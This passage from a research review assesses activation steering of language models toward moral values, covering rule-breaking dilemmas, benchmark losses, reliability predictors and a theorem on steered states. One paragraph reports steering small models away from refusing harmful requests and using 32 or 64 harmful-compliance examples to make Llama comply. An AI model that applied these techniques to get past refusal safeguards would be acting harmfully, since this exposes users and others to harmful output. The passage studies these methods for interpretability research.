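They then tried to control this sensitivity in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They built a vector for each kind of rewriting by averaging the differences in activations between the rewritten and original dilemmas. Dilemmas counted more in the average if the rewriting had made the model more likely to break the rule, and were left out if it hadn't. These vectors don't represent named values, although the one for good consequences comes close to what a utilitarian vector should do.

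On 32 new dilemmas, stronger steering made the model steadily more likely to break the rule. Each unit of α raised the probability by 2.2 percentage points with the consequences vector, 2.6 with the suffering vector and 1.7 with the relationship vector. The vectors came from one form of question, but the tests used three, with the options in both orders. The effect therefore held across some changes of wording, and a preference for one answer letter can't explain it.

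At α = 5, steering increased rule-breaking more than a system prompt that told the model to give the added context more weight. At α = −5, it reduced rule-breaking more than the opposite prompt did for suffering and relationships, but not for consequences.

Sauter and Schirmer conclude that steering controls how sensitive the model is to context, but their control test suggests a different interpretation. When they added the same vectors to the original dilemmas, where nobody mentions good consequences, suffering or relatives, rule-breaking rose by 2.5, 2.8 and 2.0 points per unit of α. These increases are as large as those in the rewritten dilemmas.

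The next table works out what this means for the consequences vector, using the straight lines that Sauter and Schirmer fitted to their results. The figures are percentage-point changes in the probability of breaking the rule, measured from the original dilemma without steering. (The fitted line gives −0.6 where the true figure is 0.)

| | α = 0 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original dilemma | −0.6 | 11.9 |
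| Dilemma with good consequences stated | 8.9 | 19.9 |
| Difference made by the consequences | 9.5 | 8.0 |

With the vector active in both versions, stating the good consequences makes slightly less difference than it does without the vector. The other two vectors show the same pattern. The lines were fitted separately, so the small decrease may not be meaningful, but there is no sign of the large increase that greater sensitivity to consequences would produce. The vector seems to make the model more willing to break rules regardless of the facts.

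A utilitarian should be more willing to break a rule only when doing so brings a large benefit. A steered model's decision to break a rule can therefore look utilitarian in one dilemma, but varying the facts may show that steering has made the model more willing to break rules regardless of the benefit. This matters in practice because someone who deploys a steered model would normally apply the steering vector to every request, including those where breaking a rule does no good.

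### What stronger steering costs

Sauter and Schirmer also ran three standard tests at each strength. MMLU has exam questions from many subjects. In HellaSwag, the model picks the sentence that plausibly comes next, and in ETHICS it makes moral judgements. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two of these tests.

| Test and vector | α = −5 | α = −3 | α = 0 | α = 3 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
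| MMLU, consequences | 67.7 | 68.2 | 68.8 | 68.5 | 67.8 |
| MMLU, suffering | 65.8 | 67.5 | 68.8 | 68.3 | 66.9 |
| MMLU, relationships | 65.7 | 67.3 | 68.8 | 68.2 | 67.0 |
| ETHICS, consequences | 61.5 | 63.7 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 64.2 |
| ETHICS, suffering | 62.8 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 64.0 | 62.2 |
| ETHICS, relationships | 64.9 | 65.3 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 65.3 |

General knowledge scores fell by only about 3 points at most. HellaSwag scores also fell at extreme steering strengths, although for the consequences and suffering vectors, some steering gave slightly better scores than none, by less than a point.

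The ETHICS averages understate the losses on some parts of the test. The model scored 49.7% on duties and 50.1% on justice at every strength. These scores are about what guessing would give, so these two of the test's five parts couldn't show any damage, and including them makes the average look more stable. On everyday moral judgement, the suffering vector lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 58.6% at α = −5. At α = 5, it lowered accuracy from 70.1% to 61.2% on judgements of welfare and from 86.8% to 78.3% on judgements of character. Steering a model to ignore emotional appeals may therefore also make it worse at recognising ordinary wrongdoing.

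All three tests offer fixed options, so they can't measure whether a steered model still writes coherently. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's logic scores give some indication of this. In Llama, steering improved the profile match by 0.21 and lowered the logic score by 0.54, while the prompt improved the match by 0.24 and lowered the logic score by only 0.18. In Qwen, adding steering to the prompt left the match almost unchanged (0.543 compared with 0.541) and lowered the logic score by another 0.74.

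Part of this loss may come from the judge. Poole and Jahanbakhsh observe that advice based on self-interested values received lower logic scores even with only a prompt, and that people rated answers from the prompted adapters more leniently than GPT-4o did. But the gap for self-interested values under the prompt was only 0.18 points, while adding steering to the same prompt in Llama lowered scores by 0.65 points for the same target values. Judge bias against particular values therefore probably explains only a small part of the loss.

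The experiments applied every vector at a strength of 1. This strength was chosen by trying several settings on Llama and weighting gains in logic and value equally, with less tuning for Qwen. Weaker steering might have damaged the reasoning less, but it would probably also have left the answers further from the person's priorities.

A weak steering vector may barely change which value the text reflects, while a strong one damages the text. Xu and Sun found this when they steered along the difference between Kantian ethics and utilitarianism. Bas and Novak also found that steering reduced coherence far more than prompting did. Prompting avoids much of this damage because it doesn't directly alter the model's activations.

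### Predicting where a vector will fail

An average effect can conceal many cases where steering does nothing or backfires. Braun looked for the cause in Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of two-option questions, some of them about ethics and politics. The measure is the gap between the model's scores (logits) for the option that shows the behaviour, y⁺, and the one that doesn't, y⁻:

effect = [logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)] with steering − [logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)] without steering

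If the gap is 1.0 without steering and 0.4 with it, the effect is −0.6, so steering pushed that answer the wrong way. The share of questions with a negative effect shows how unreliable a vector is, even when its average effect is positive.

Braun found that behaviours were easier to steer reliably when their training examples agreed more closely on a direction. Agreement here is the average cosine between each pair's difference in activations and the steering vector, which is the mean of those differences. Suppose the differences for two pairs are (3, 0.3) and (3, −0.3). The steering vector is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine of about 0.995 with it. If the differences are instead (3, 4) and (3, −4), the steering vector is still (3, 0), but it fits both pairs less well, with cosines of only 0.6.

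The other predictor is how well the vector separates the two kinds of answer. Braun drew a line through the average activation for each kind and projected the individual activations onto it. Steering was less reliable when the two groups overlapped heavily along this line. Braun suggests this is because the model doesn't represent some behaviours along a single straight line.

That explanation is plausible for human values. Benevolence may mean comforting someone in one case and telling them an unwelcome truth in another, and an average of the two may suit neither. Researchers could compute both predictors before they steer a value. However, Braun tested them on only one model and used answer options instead of free text. Passing these checks also wouldn't establish value faithfulness, because a style shared by every benevolent example could pass them.

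In earlier experiments that Braun reviews, how easily each behaviour could be steered was strongly correlated between two models, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the behaviour or its examples. Steering had smaller effects when the researchers added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and vectors carried over best when the model already showed the behaviour without steering. This is a limitation because people mostly want to steer towards values that a model doesn't already express. The finding also fits the poor results for people who value dominance.

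### Internal states that no prompt can produce

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, steering puts a model into internal states that no prompt can produce exactly. This is a reason for caution when steering produces a good Kantian argument, because the vector may not have brought out a Kantian standard that the model already had.

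The proof relies on the fact that a model can read only a finite number of different prompts, because its vocabulary and input length are limited. At any layer, those prompts produce a finite number of points in a continuous space. Adding a vector moves one of these points, and the moved point is extremely unlikely to land exactly on another.

To make this precise, let r be the model's state at some token of one prompt, r′ its state at some token of another, and v the steering vector with its strength included. The states match only if

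g = |r′ − (r + v)|² = 0

All three quantities depend on the model's weights. If the functions inside the model are real-analytic (each equals its own Taylor series around every point), then g is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or has zero probability of being zero at randomly drawn weights. For example, (x − 2)² is zero only at x = 2, and a number drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being exactly 2. Mishra and colleagues therefore need to find only one set of weights where g isn't zero to show that a match has zero probability for a given pair of prompts. There are finitely many pairs to consider, so the total probability of a match is also zero.

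Trained weights aren't random, so the proof relies on an earlier result that a finite number of ordinary training steps doesn't create such coincidences if the initial weights were random. Steering vectors aren't random either. A mean-difference vector is computed from the model's own activations, so the researchers treat it as another function of the weights. They also prove that if a vector is designed to match another prompt's state exactly at one token, the states will almost surely differ at the next.

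The proof concerns exact equality between numbers of unlimited precision. It doesn't cover the rounding that real computers do, although experiments with a heavily rounded model gave similar results. More importantly, Mishra and colleagues don't establish how close a steered state could come to one that a prompt can produce. A difference in the tenth decimal place would satisfy the theorem but probably wouldn't affect the text.

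Their experiments give some evidence about the distance. They steered three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, either away from refusing harmful requests or towards an "evil" persona, using ten prompts for each. A search algorithm tried every token in the vocabulary to find one that reproduced the recorded state. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered states but failed at the first token for every steered state. When the researchers chose the closest tokens anyway, these usually spelled out the original prompt, and running that prompt produced the unsteered answer. The steered state was therefore a displaced version of the original state, not one that a different request would have produced.

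In this search, the researchers assumed that the matching prompt has the same length as the original, so they also tried longer prompts containing up to 64 examples of a model complying with harmful requests. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama often complied too, but its internal states were further from the steered ones than with no examples. The researchers infer that steering and prompting produce similar behavior through different internal processes. They may be right, but a long series of examples would change the states anyway, so the greater distance isn't strong evidence of different processes.

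The result makes steered text weaker evidence about the unsteered model. If a steered model writes Answer B, which applies a Kantian standard and refuses to lie, this shows how the later layers process an internal state that the vector has shifted, but not that the model would apply the same standard to an ordinary dilemma without steering, since no dilemma puts it into that state. Steering also leaves the weights unchanged, so it gives the model no lasting commitment to Kantian duty.

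However, the theorem doesn't show that steered reasoning is artificial. The result it builds on also implies that two differently worded prompts almost never lead to the same state, even if both ask for Kantian advice, so an exact match is the wrong test of whether two states express the same value. The theorem doesn't rule out a prompt that produces the same text as steering, and Xu and Sun's instruction made models reason in Kantian terms much more clearly than any of their vectors did. A more informative test would be whether the later layers process steered and instructed states in the same way, for example by relying on the same facts of the case.

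When Xu and Sun copied a model's activations from a Kantian instruction into a neutral prompt, most of the Kantian reasoning did not appear. Giving a model activations that a real prompt can produce may therefore not be enough to make it reason from the intended value.

A vector that steers text toward a value also may not be the model's own representation of that value. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argues that many different edits at one layer can have indistinguishable effects on behaviour. For example, if the later layers ignored the third number in a state, adding (1, 0, 0) or (1, 0, 5) would produce the same text. In practice, Braun found that seven ways of prompting for the same behaviour gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. A researcher therefore can't tell from benevolent text which of these directions,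 if any, the model uses when it judges a case without steering.
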